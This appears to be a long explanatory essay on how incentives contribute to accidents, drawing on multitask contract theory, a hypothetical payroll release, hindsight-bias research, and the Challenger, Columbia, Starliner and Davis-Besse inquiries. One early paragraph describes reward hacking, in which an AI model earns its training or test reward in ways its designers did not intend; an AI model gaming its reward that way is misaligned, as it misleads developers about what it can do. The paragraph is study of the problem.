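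Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which the agent can switch effort freely between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it, so a fixed wage is best. They use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. Contracts for commercial buildings often include one, and they suggest this is because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality.

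An employer can set a dangerous bonus without making a mistake, because B₁ and B₂ include only benefits to the employer. If a failure mostly hurts customers or the public, the bonus that suits the company may be much too strong for everyone else.

The model also implies remedies besides a smaller bonus. The company could give the hard-to-measure work to someone else, such as a tester who has no release bonus, although Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that speed and quality often can't be split between people. Or it could start measuring the safety work. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models an employer who can pay for an inspection that reveals whether the agent took safety measures. At the payroll company, a count of skipped tests would do the same.

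Researchers have applied the same theory to AI systems. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) warns that training a system hard on the measurable part of a task may make it worse at the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the theory to explain reward hacking, in which a model earns its training or test reward in a way its designers did not intend. An AI developer can have this problem both in how it rewards its model and in how it rewards the people who decide when to release it.

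### A release that should have waited

Suppose the payroll company's release has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident if the team runs the slow-bank test, and a 3% chance if they skip it. An incident would cost the company $20 million, mostly in lost customers. Running the test means releasing after the end of the quarter, which costs the company $100,000 and the head of product her $50,000 bonus.

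Skipping the test adds two percentage points to the risk of a $20 million loss, which is an expected cost of $400,000. The delay costs $100,000, so the company should delay. American courts often make the same comparison when deciding whether someone was negligent. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) traces this comparison to a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant may be liable for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the loss.

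The head of product, by contrast, loses her $50,000 bonus if she delays. Delaying makes up for that only if she would otherwise bear at least 12.5% of the $400,000 added loss. If the incident happened, that share would be $2.5 million of her own money, which few managers could pay. Suppose instead that the worst she faces is dismissal, and that she would give $500,000 to avoid it. Skipping the test makes dismissal two percentage points more likely, so she loses $10,000 on average, a fifth of the bonus.

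Anyone who knew these figures before the release could have predicted that she would be tempted to skip the test. Nobody could have predicted the incident, since 97% of such releases cause no trouble. But if she keeps skipping the test, an incident becomes more likely than not by the 23rd release, so an incentive can make a failure predictable even if nobody can predict when it will happen.

The calculation assumes she cares only about money and knows the risks. Most people also prefer not to harm their customers, and she may believe the risk is far below 3%. The example shows which way the bonus pushes her and roughly how hard, but she could still decide to run the test.

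She may not learn from experience that skipping the test is risky. If each release has a 3% risk of failure without the test, there is still a 54% chance that 20 in a row will pass safely. With the test, the chance would be 82%. Suppose the team began by thinking it equally likely that skipping the test was harmless and that it tripled the risk. After 20 safe releases, they should be only about 60% confident that it was harmless. I'd be surprised if many teams stayed that doubtful. By then they might skip the test from habit, without thinking about anybody's bonus, which is closer to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued when she challenged incentive explanations of the *Challenger* disaster.

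### What would have happened otherwise

An analyst who calls the bonus a cause is claiming that something would have gone differently without it. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on accident investigation, describes how analysts use this counterfactual reasoning to separate causes from circumstances that were merely present. In one technique, the analyst puts the events in order, asks whether the earlier ones were necessary and sufficient for the later ones, and then looks for other explanations that fit.

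The chapter's example is a 1999 fire in the engine room of a cargo ship, the *Nanticoke*. Fuel sprayed from a filter on a generator and caught fire on a hot surface. Both the leak and the hot surface were necessary, but either of two engine parts could have lit the fuel, and only further tests could show which one did. Before the fire, the engineer had reused an old copper gasket because the ship carried no spares. An investigator looking for incentives would want to know who saved money on spares, but would have to show that a new gasket would have prevented the leak before blaming the spares budget. Reusing a gasket need not cause serious trouble, and an earlier modification had removed the grooves that helped it seal.

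The payroll investigators have two such links to check. The first is whether the test would have prevented the double payments. The risk is 1% even with the test, so on the percentages alone, one in three incidents after a skipped test would have happened anyway. But the investigators can run the test on the faulty release and see whether it catches the error. The second link is whether the head of product would have skipped the test without a bonus, and they can't rerun her decision. If there is a 50% chance that she would have, the chance that the bonus made the difference is one in two if the test catches the error, and one in three if nobody can run the test on that release.

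Investigators can also overlook two incentives when either would have been enough on its own. Suppose a large customer had threatened to leave if the release was late, and either that threat or the bonus would have led her to skip the test. An investigator who considers removing only one incentive at a time will conclude that neither mattered, because she would still have skipped the test. Asking what she would have done without either incentive avoids this mistake.

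### Tests for a real case

Real investigators rarely have such tidy percentages, so they need other evidence. No single tradition supplies the list below, which combines ideas from accident investigation, economics, psychology and law:

1. A record of the incentive exists from before the failure.
2. The investigators can name a decision that the incentive bore on.
3. The person who made the decision knew about the incentive.
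4. Similar failures happened where the incentive was similar, and fewer happened where it was not.
5. The explanation produced a prediction that could have failed.

"On Thursday the head of product asked the team to skip the slow-bank test" identifies a decision, which "commercial pressure" does not. It also matters who knew about the incentive, because it can't directly influence someone who has never heard of it. The engineers may not have known about the bonus, in which case it could have influenced them only through the head of product's request.

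A bonus can be on record, relevant and known to everyone without changing what people do, so the investigators need a comparison. Suppose the company's logs cover 160 releases. The team skipped the test before 18 of the 40 releases made in the last week of a quarter (45%) and before 6 of the other 120 (5%). This is good evidence that the end of the quarter mattered, but weaker evidence that the bonus did, because customers or investors might also have wanted releases by then.

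A prediction can help to separate these explanations. If she skipped the test because of the bonus, she should have stopped skipping it in quarters when she had already earned the bonus. The investigators should write this prediction down before they check it. If she skipped the test just as often after earning the bonus, they should probably drop the bonus as the main explanation.

Comparison will often be the hardest test to meet, because most investigations examine one accident. Investigators may have to compare it with other teams or earlier years at the same company. If they have only the record, the decision and the knowledge, they can reasonably report that the incentive may have contributed, but not that removing it would have prevented the failure.

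### Hindsight bias

Investigators already know the outcome when they examine all of this evidence. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that made this bias famous. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group was not told the outcome, while four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage.

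In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For a British victory, the estimate rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the average increase was still 9.2 points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Investigators face the same risk with incentives. A $50,000 bonus may look far more important after an incident than it did before, even though the bonus hasn't changed.

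Some of the change may be legitimate. Fischhoff accepts that people can learn something real about a situation from its outcome, and investigators do learn from accidents. The mistake is to assume that the people involved knew the same things before the accident.

FORRT's replication page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the study and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis that pooled the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both also studied depressive symptoms and their summaries contain a nearly identical sentence. The size of the effect in Fischhoff's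 original design is therefore uncertain. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of settings, so the evidence for it no longer depends on that design alone.

Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment is closer to a post-mortem. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood costing $1 million. The operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who considered the question before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those who were told that a flood had happened, 56.9% said the city should have hired one. Some of the second group also heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but they found the city liable about as often as the rest. The participants were students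 deciding alone after a 30-minute recording, so the exact gap may not carry over to professional investigators.

A warning about hindsight bias at the top of a post-mortem is therefore unlikely to help much. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might work better, which is why records from before the failure are useful. Investigators could also give outside engineers the paperwork for ten releases, including the one that failed, without revealing the results, and ask which they would have delayed. If the engineers would have delayed most of them, the company had been taking the same risk for some time. If they would have delayed none, the investigators should be much less confident that the failure was predictable.

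### Ordinary deadlines and blame

Another complaint is that deadlines explain nothing because every company has them. This is a fair criticism of a report that mentions only "schedule pressure", since something every company shares can't explain why one failed and another did not. A shared pressure can still be a cause, though, and a regulator might want to change it across the whole industry.

But incentives differ much more between companies than the complaint assumes. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe fast-food chains in which franchise owners paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. They also cite research on electronics firms, in which difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead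 of using independent agents. This evidence doesn't concern accidents, but it shows that the strength of rewards varies even between similar businesses, and an investigator needs that variation to make a comparison. "Missing this deadline cost the person who could waive the test $50,000" is a stronger finding than "the company had a deadline" because an investigator can check it against other teams and other quarters.

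An incentive finding implies that another person in the same job would have been tempted to do the same, so it should lead to improvements in the system. Some people suspect that naming incentives is just a way of blaming individuals, and "She did it for the bonus" does sound like an accusation. People who expect to read that about themselves may stop talking to investigators. Fischhoff calls it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people who have erred in a fallible system without doing something to improve it.

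If a manager skipped the test but five others with the same bonus always ran it, the bonus explains less of her decision and her own judgement explains more. The post-mortem should report that, even if the company has promised a blameless review.

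## Challenger and Columbia: two inquiries into the same agency

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. In February 2003 another shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its way back to Earth, and seven more people died. NASA, the American space agency, ran both missions. Each accident led to a public inquiry that examined NASA itself as well as the part that failed, so the second inquiry could check what NASA had done about the first one's findings.

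### The night before the launch

Two booster rockets supplied most of the shuttle's thrust at lift-off. Morton Thiokol made their motors and shipped each one in four segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. When the motor lit, the pressure opened each joint slightly, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that using a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

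The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

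Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, asked Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that a motor was ready, but that night he and his colleagues felt they had to prove it was not, and they couldn't. The evidence against launching was weaker that evening than it looks now. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold increased the danger, and although the worst leak past a ring had come on the coldest flight, gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C).

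At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He didn't mention the argument about the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had settled it. The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who approved the launch lacked important facts and would very probably have waited if they had known them.

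Congress held its own inquiry, using the Commission's database, and disagreed. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found no evidence that telling senior managers would have changed the outcome. NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the joint in August 1985, nobody had proposed grounding the fleet, and NASA had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month repair programme. The Committee therefore concluded that the main failure was years of poor technical decisions.

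Neither inquiry had much evidence for what would have happened otherwise. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected had he known how many engineers opposed the launch, but he said this after the accident, when almost anyone would have said the same. The disagreement still matters because better reporting might fix a failure of communication, whereas years of flying with a known fault raise the question of what incentives NASA had to continue.

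### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a routine and economical way into space, and each flight would cost less the more often the shuttle flew. The agency planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It struggled to fly nine in 1985, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission found that commitments to customers had put pressure on the whole system. It was cautious about the effect on safety, writing that these commitments "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

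The Commission's evidence on spare parts is more definite. NASA should have had 50,000 spare items in stock by early 1986 but had 32,000. It had cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million the shuttle programme needed for spares and other logistics. Workers therefore took parts from one shuttle to fly another, including 45 for *Challenger* before its last flight. Postponing $11.2 million of purchases in one year would add $32.8 million to the bills of the next two years. The Commission thought this made no financial sense, but it does make sense for a manager who has to meet this year's budget and may have a different job when the larger bill arrives.

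Because of the launch schedule, NASA also held the formal readiness review for *Challenger* while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. When that shuttle's boosters came back, inspectors found more O-ring damage, but too late for the reviewers to consider it.

The Commission's best evidence that deadlines affected safety came from Centaur, a booster NASA planned to use to launch two spacecraft from the shuttle's cargo bay in May 1986. If they missed that launch period, they would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Engineers planned safety improvements for a military version of Centaur, which had no such deadline, but NASA did not approve the same improvements for the two boosters that had to fly in May. After the *Challenger* accident removed the deadline, NASA allotted more than $75 million to improve them. The accident had also made everyone more cautious by then,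 but the difference between the military and civilian versions predated it.

Rumours after the Challenger accident suggested that the White House had wanted the crew in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. Everyone with a key part in the launch decision denied under oath that there had been any outside intervention, and the Commission found no evidence of it. However, the House Committee on Science and Technology, which had authorised the money, held Congress and the administration partly responsible for the flight rate, since both had demanded a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices.

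### What Thiokol's contract rewarded

Incentives are easiest to find in Thiokol's contract, which put them in writing before the accident. The GAO, Congress's auditor, describes the terms in *Space Shuttle Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988). NASA paid Thiokol's costs plus a target fee. If the work cost less than planned, Thiokol kept 60 cents of each dollar saved, up to a limit. If it cost more, the fee could fall by up to 40 cents for each extra dollar. The fee rose by 12.5 percent if all the motors worked. If a motor failure destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew, NASA could cut the fee by $10 million, but only if it could show that the joint had not met the contract's specifications.

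For work before the accident, Thiokol received $6.9 million for saving money and $2.4 million for motors that performed successfully. These sums exaggerate how much more the contract paid for savings than for success, because the $2.4 million covered only the first seven of 23 pairs of motors. At the same rate, success with all 23 pairs would have paid about $7.9 million, against about $10.8 million for the savings Thiokol was forecasting. Some of the savings also weren't real. NASA's contracting officer found that Thiokol had overstated its original price by about $2.2 million, which made it easier to finish below the target.

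The Associated Press' *NASA Awarded Thiokol Bonus of $75 Million* (1986) took a much larger figure than GAO's from the House Committee's report. GAO's figures cover incentive fees on only one of the contract's four parts, which may explain some of the gap.

None of the fee terms GAO describes paid Thiokol to launch on a particular day. If the company's managers had considered only the fee, they should have recommended waiting, since a delay put little of it at risk and a lost shuttle could cost the company $10 million. The contract doesn't neatly explain the slow repair of the joint either, because NASA was already paying Thiokol's costs, plus a fee, to redesign it.

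The next production contract, which NASA and Thiokol were negotiating at the time of the launch, was worth far more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, the company faced possible competition for billion-dollar work that it had held alone since 1973, and a NASA official said its executives "naturally were not pleased". They had an obvious reason to avoid annoying NASA. GAO reports that NASA considered that Thiokol might claim in court to have recommended the launch under economic duress.

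The contract negotiations may have contributed to the decision, but the evidence, including that possible claim, doesn't show that they did. The incentive was on record and bore on a decision that investigators can identify, and a senior vice-president would probably have known about the talks. But Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to his thinking, and there is no similar decision made without a contract at stake to compare with this one.

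GAO's earlier report, *Space Shuttle* (1986), had also warned that the only supplier of a critical part may have little incentive to find and correct safety problems, because the customer cannot go elsewhere. For most of the programme, Thiokol could have felt too secure to treat the joint as urgent. Anxiety about the new contract could later have made it reluctant to argue with NASA.

The contract changed after the accident. Thiokol accepted a $10 million cut in its fee, on condition that NASA did not formally find the company responsible, and carried out an estimated $505 million of redesign and recovery work without a fee. But the restructured contract covered more work, so the most Thiokol could earn rose from $84.4 million to $86 million. For later work, NASA replaced the savings formula with an award based on its own judgement. Half the award depended on the quality and timeliness of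 certain events, such as delivering a set of motors, and half on broader matters, including cost control and quality assurance. A contractor can't game a judgement as easily as a formula, but NASA could still have gone on rewarding punctuality if it badly wanted flights.

### Vaughan's argument

The sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted a case in which an organisation had broken its own rules, and *Challenger* seemed ideal. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she said the Commission's report made NASA's people look like "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". Her article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls this the amoral calculator model, in which people weigh costs against benefits and intentionally do wrong because of self-interest, money or politics.

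If managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule, as the model holds, the records should show them breaking safety rules to keep flying. Vaughan closely studied the three most controversial decisions, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her, and found that each had followed NASA's rules. Mulloy, for example, had placed a formal restriction on launches because of the damaged rings and then waived it six times in a row before *Challenger*, but a waiver was NASA's official procedure for accepting a known exception. Vaughan told Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that she "had made a tremendous mistake" in her reading of the disaster, and that the Commission had made one too.

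Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, offered a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. It is a group's gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. At NASA, the same sequence recurred:

1. A flight came back with a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the problem.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
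4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again, safely.

The original design allowed no damage to the rings. But Thiokol had cut pieces out of some rings and found that they still sealed with an eighth of an inch missing. Scorching much shallower than that seemed tolerable, so the engineers accepted it. After that, only damage worse than the previous flight's caused alarm. They were comparing each flight with what they had already accepted, no longer with the original standard, and nobody thought they were gambling.

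Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the layers and specialisms of a large organisation keep people from seeing what others know, even if nobody is hiding anything. For example, a senior manager reads in a summary that engineers have analysed the problem and accepted the risk. She argued that the teleconference went wrong partly because everyone kept to NASA's usual standards, which called for data, while Boisjoly had photographs and a strong opinion.

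Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. NASA's managers had called off the previous day's attempt because of crosswinds, and Hardy deferred to the contractor. Managers determined to launch whatever the risk would be unlikely to do either. But the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that NASA had waived some of its own launch criteria on the morning of the launch without a valid technical reason, and that the head of Marshall's shuttle office may have broken a directive by not reporting the teleconference. These findings don't settle the matter, because Vaughan's claim is about the rules as insiders understood them, but they suggest that insiders had come to interpret those rules rather loosely.

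Vaughan's evidence is strong against the claim that managers knowingly risked seven lives that night to keep to a schedule, but much weaker against the claim that budgets and schedules shaped what NASA had come to accept. Each time a ring came back scorched, refusing to accept the damage would have meant grounding the fleet and disappointing customers. Without that pressure, the engineers might have stopped the first time. After enough repetitions, nobody needed to think about the schedule because the accepted standard already reflected it. Vaughan seems to agree with much of this. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, reports her view that decisions by politicians, as well as by NASA's engineers and managers, combined to produce both disasters.

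An incentive that acts so early is harder to prove. Schedule pressure affected the entire shuttle programme, so it can't by itself explain why the booster joint failed rather than another part. People also get used to small faults even when there is no deadline. The Centaur decisions show that dates affected NASA's safety choices, but they don't concern O-rings. Better evidence would be a dated record showing that managers accepted damage to the joint more readily when the schedule was tight.

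The explanation also affects the remedy, since replacing the managers would have helped much only if they had been amoral calculators.

### Columbia and the foam

About 82 seconds after *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. On 1 February, during the return to Earth, hot gas entered through the hole and the wing failed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced how NASA had come to tolerate such strikes. The design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, yet it had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because shuttles kept coming home after losing foam, NASA increasingly treated the damage as a maintenance job. In October 2002, foam from the same area of the tank hit a booster. Managers ordered a study, but two more shuttles,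 the second of them *Columbia*, took off before it was finished.

NASA was also working to a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was far over budget, and the White House and Congress had put the programme on a kind of probation. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Board concluded that this deadline had begun to influence decisions, including the handling of the October foam strike, since a thorough response might have delayed later flights. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the deadline was on record before the accident and the managers who let the next shuttles fly knew about it.

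The deadline explains less of what happened while *Columbia* was in orbit. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have taken. The manager in charge of the mission cancelled one request after finding no official requirement for the images. Some managers thought foam was too light to do serious harm, and some believed the crew could not have repaired the wing. Concern about later flights may have made these beliefs easier to accept, but it is hard to show that managers held them for that reason. The engineers were in the same position as Lund 17 years earlier, because they had to prove that the wing was in danger before anyone would get them the pictures they needed to prove it.

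The Board decided early to examine NASA's history, budgets and politics, and gave organisational causes as much weight as the foam. It described many of these causes as "culture", but *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a news report on the findings, quotes a list that also includes compromises made to get the shuttle approved, years of limited resources, and schedule pressure. At least two of these concern what NASA and its political sponsors stood to gain or lose.

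The safety staff had offered little resistance. In 1986 the Rogers Commission noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. In the chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the Board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the Board's conclusion that a silent safety programme, schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected results had all returned to NASA by 2003.

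The pattern had come back even though most of the managers had changed, which seems to match Vaughan's prediction. This isn't independent support for her theory, because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents.

### What NASA did about it

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations, and 15 of them were conditions for flying again. The main organisational ones asked NASA to:

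- keep to a flight schedule that its resources could support
- train the managers who run a mission to deal with unexpected safety problems
- arrange for pictures of every shuttle in orbit as a matter of routine
- create an independent engineering authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost, to control technical requirements and waivers
- give the headquarters safety office direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, and its own resources
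- reorganise the office that coordinated the different parts of the shuttle
- prepare a detailed plan for the last three changes before the next flight, and report on progress to Congress every year

Of these, the engineering authority comes closest to changing incentives. Under the old arrangement, the programme managers who granted waivers also had to meet the launch date.

According to BTW Media, NASA changed how its mission managers worked and created independent engineering capacity, and an outside task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 conditions. The three it missed were all technical, including stopping the fuel tank from shedding debris. The tank had to survive a launch, but NASA needed only a plan for the deepest reforms before it could fly, and a task group can approve a plan fairly easily. The results therefore don't show that the organisation was easier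 to fix than the tank. When *Discovery* flew in July 2005, its tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights again for a year.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) used the history of orbital launches around the world to examine whether organisations generally learn from such failures. It measured separately how well an organisation's past failures and past successes predicted the performance of its later launches. Organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failure faded more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how much they learned. These findings suggest that NASA should have learned a great deal from *Challenger*, but it may have concluded from the 87 successful flights between the two accidents that foam was harmless.

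The result should be treated with caution for a statistical reason. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which cites Madsen and Desai among the studies that found learning from failure, applied the standard method to simulated data in which nobody learned anything and still got strong and significant results. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Four companies each launch four rockets and lose one, the first company on its first launch, the second on its second, and so on. Of the ten launches by companies that had not yet failed, six succeeded, or 60 percent. All six launches after a failure succeeded. The success rate rose only because each company had exactly one failure, so every launch after it was bound to succeed. Using improved methods and data on liver transplants, the paper found no direct evidence of learning from failure. This doesn't prove Madsen and Desai wrong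 about rockets, but their finding is weak evidence on its own.

### Starliner

A more recent NASA investigation reached some similar conclusions. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the space station on a test flight. Its thrusters malfunctioned, and the astronauts came home months late in another company's capsule. In February 2026 NASA published its investigation team's findings and classed the flight as a Type A mishap. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that the two shuttle losses were in the same category, and that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Wattles, in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*, quotes a finding of critical weaknesses in NASA's model for overseeing its contractor. After an earlier, uncrewed Starliner test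 went wrong, a NASA and Boeing review had already identified organisational problems in Boeing's work.

According to Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman also described something close to an incentive when he said that the agency's goal of keeping two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions. A remark at a news conference is weaker evidence than a dated record of a particular decision, but this one is specific enough for investigators to check. It also complicates GAO's 1986 warning, because although a second supplier gives a customer an alternative, a customer determined to keep two suppliers may find it hard to turn either of them down.

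## Davis-Besse: a nuclear operator examines its own priorities

Both shuttle inquiries came from outside NASA, but the company that ran Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, investigated itself. In August 2002 it reported that its managers had focused too much on production. The damage that prompted the investigation had injured nobody, but GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue to confront the US commercial nuclear industry since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

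### A hole in the reactor's lid

The reactor sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. Control rods enter through nozzles in the vessel's domed lid, or head. The water contains boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel. In early March 2002, workers were repairing cracked nozzles when one nozzle tipped over. Sound steel would have held it upright. Staff cleared the boric acid from the top of the head and found a cavity in the steel.

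*Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of findings by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the cavity's area as roughly 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres). The cavity went through all 6.63 inches (17 cm) of carbon steel. It left only a stainless steel liner about 3/8 of an inch (9.5 mm) thick, according to the NRC's history of the incident, *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The liner was designed to resist acid, not to contain the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

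In 1993 the industry had concluded, and the NRC had agreed, that such severe corrosion was unlikely because somebody would notice a leaking nozzle first. At Davis-Besse, signs of a leak appeared from about 1998. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters on the radiation monitors. Acid also coated the coolers inside the containment building, and staff cleaned them 17 times. Water was escaping from somewhere in the reactor system at up to 0.8 gallons (3 litres) a minute, close to the permitted limit. Photographs from 2000 show heavy deposits on the head. Staff reported all these problems but treated only the symptoms, for example by buying equipment that cleaned the coolers faster.

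### The company's own investigation

The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), produced a technical root-cause report that spring. It concluded that managers had not carried out the plant's procedures effectively, but did not explain why. Lew Myers, the chief operating officer, then appointed a second team to find out. The team presented its results to the regulator on 15 August, and the transcript is NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002).

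The team's leader, Steve Loehlein, came from another FENOC plant, and several members were outside consultants. The team drew on more than 120 interviews and about 700 documents covering over 20 years. Its chart of events and causes held nearly a thousand items and was 126 feet (38 metres) long when printed. The team numbered and filed the evidence behind each fact so that a reader who doubted a conclusion could check it.

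For part of the work, the team treated the acid as a hazard and the reactor head as its target, and listed nearly fifty barriers that should have kept the two apart. Cleaning the head was the most important barrier, because nobody could inspect steel under a layer of acid. The plant's procedure already required staff to remove the acid and find the leak. The team concluded that following the procedure would have prevented the damage.

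The team's main explanation was a "less than adequate nuclear safety focus". According to FENOC's slides, the plant had come to accept degraded equipment because its managers concentrated on production and did only the minimum that the regulations required. Loehlein did not object to the aim of producing power. He said that in the late 1980s and early 1990s Davis-Besse had produced plenty while still taking safety seriously. But by the late 1990s its managers believed that the plant was safe if it complied with the rules, and staff could put up with a faulty part if they could justify calling it operable.

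Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel, pointed out that the plant had not been doing even the minimum, because it had broken its own boric acid procedure. Loehlein agreed. The managers had been complying with the rules as they understood them, and they did not think acid on the head was a compliance issue.

The investigators' best evidence that priorities had changed was the difference between how staff handled acid on the head in 1991 and in 1996. In 1991 they removed all of it and repaired the leaks before restarting. In 1996 they left acid in place, reasoning that the head was hot and dry acid would not corrode it. This was true of dry acid, but a 1987 study at the plant had warned that a leak underneath could cause severe corrosion even on very hot metal. The team dated the change to the mid-1990s, when the plant's owner had only one reactor, people believed the plant was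 fighting for survival, and cost control became a major concern.

### Bonuses and radiation doses

Senior managers' bonuses had also shifted towards production. Loehlein, who gave no percentages, told the NRC that in the mid-1990s the bonus scheme had given safety fairly consistent weight at every level of management. By the end of the decade, he said, top managers earned more of their bonuses from production, while bonuses at lower levels still depended mostly on safety.

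However, the team listed the bonuses as an "observation", not a cause, because it had found no connection between them and people's decisions, and the changes were fairly recent. Myers said the new scheme had come with the move to FirstEnergy in about 1997, and that he didn't think it had changed his behaviour. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been in the scheme for several years and the investigators reported directly to him. Grobe told Myers he was "very concerned" about the mismatch between senior and junior staff.

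The dates partly support the team, because staff were already leaving acid on the head in 1996, before the new bonuses began. The bonuses could still have helped to sustain the habit through the refuelling stops of 1998 and 2000, when warning signs were accumulating. FENOC's other two plants paid senior managers under the same scheme, yet Myers said those plants classified similar faults as more serious, so the bonuses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Loehlein also said that investigations like his are "never in a position to judge peoples' motivations". If that is so, the team's failure to find a connection is weak evidence that none existed.

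Staff also had an incentive goal for keeping workers' radiation doses low during refuelling stops, which may have discouraged cleaning more directly. Technicians controlled how long each person could spend on a job, and when a job needed more than its allotted dose, nobody told senior managers. Grobe asked whether dose had become a reason for not completing a job, and one of the investigators answered "Exactly." This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem again, except that the measured task was itself a form of safety. The plant could count doses every day, but nobody measured the condition of the steel under the acid. Still, the team did not consider dose a cause of the damage, and in 2000 the plant allowed extra dose and spent about 280 working hours trying to clean the head.

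FENOC's *Return to Service Plan Update* (2002) announced new executives, a new management team at the plant and a vice-president for oversight, who, according to Myers, met regularly with the board. Under "Other Relevant Improvements" it also promised to "Realign Incentive Program to increase Focus on Safety". The slides do not show how much of anyone's pay would depend on safety, so they are evidence only that FENOC intended to change pay.

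### Six more weeks

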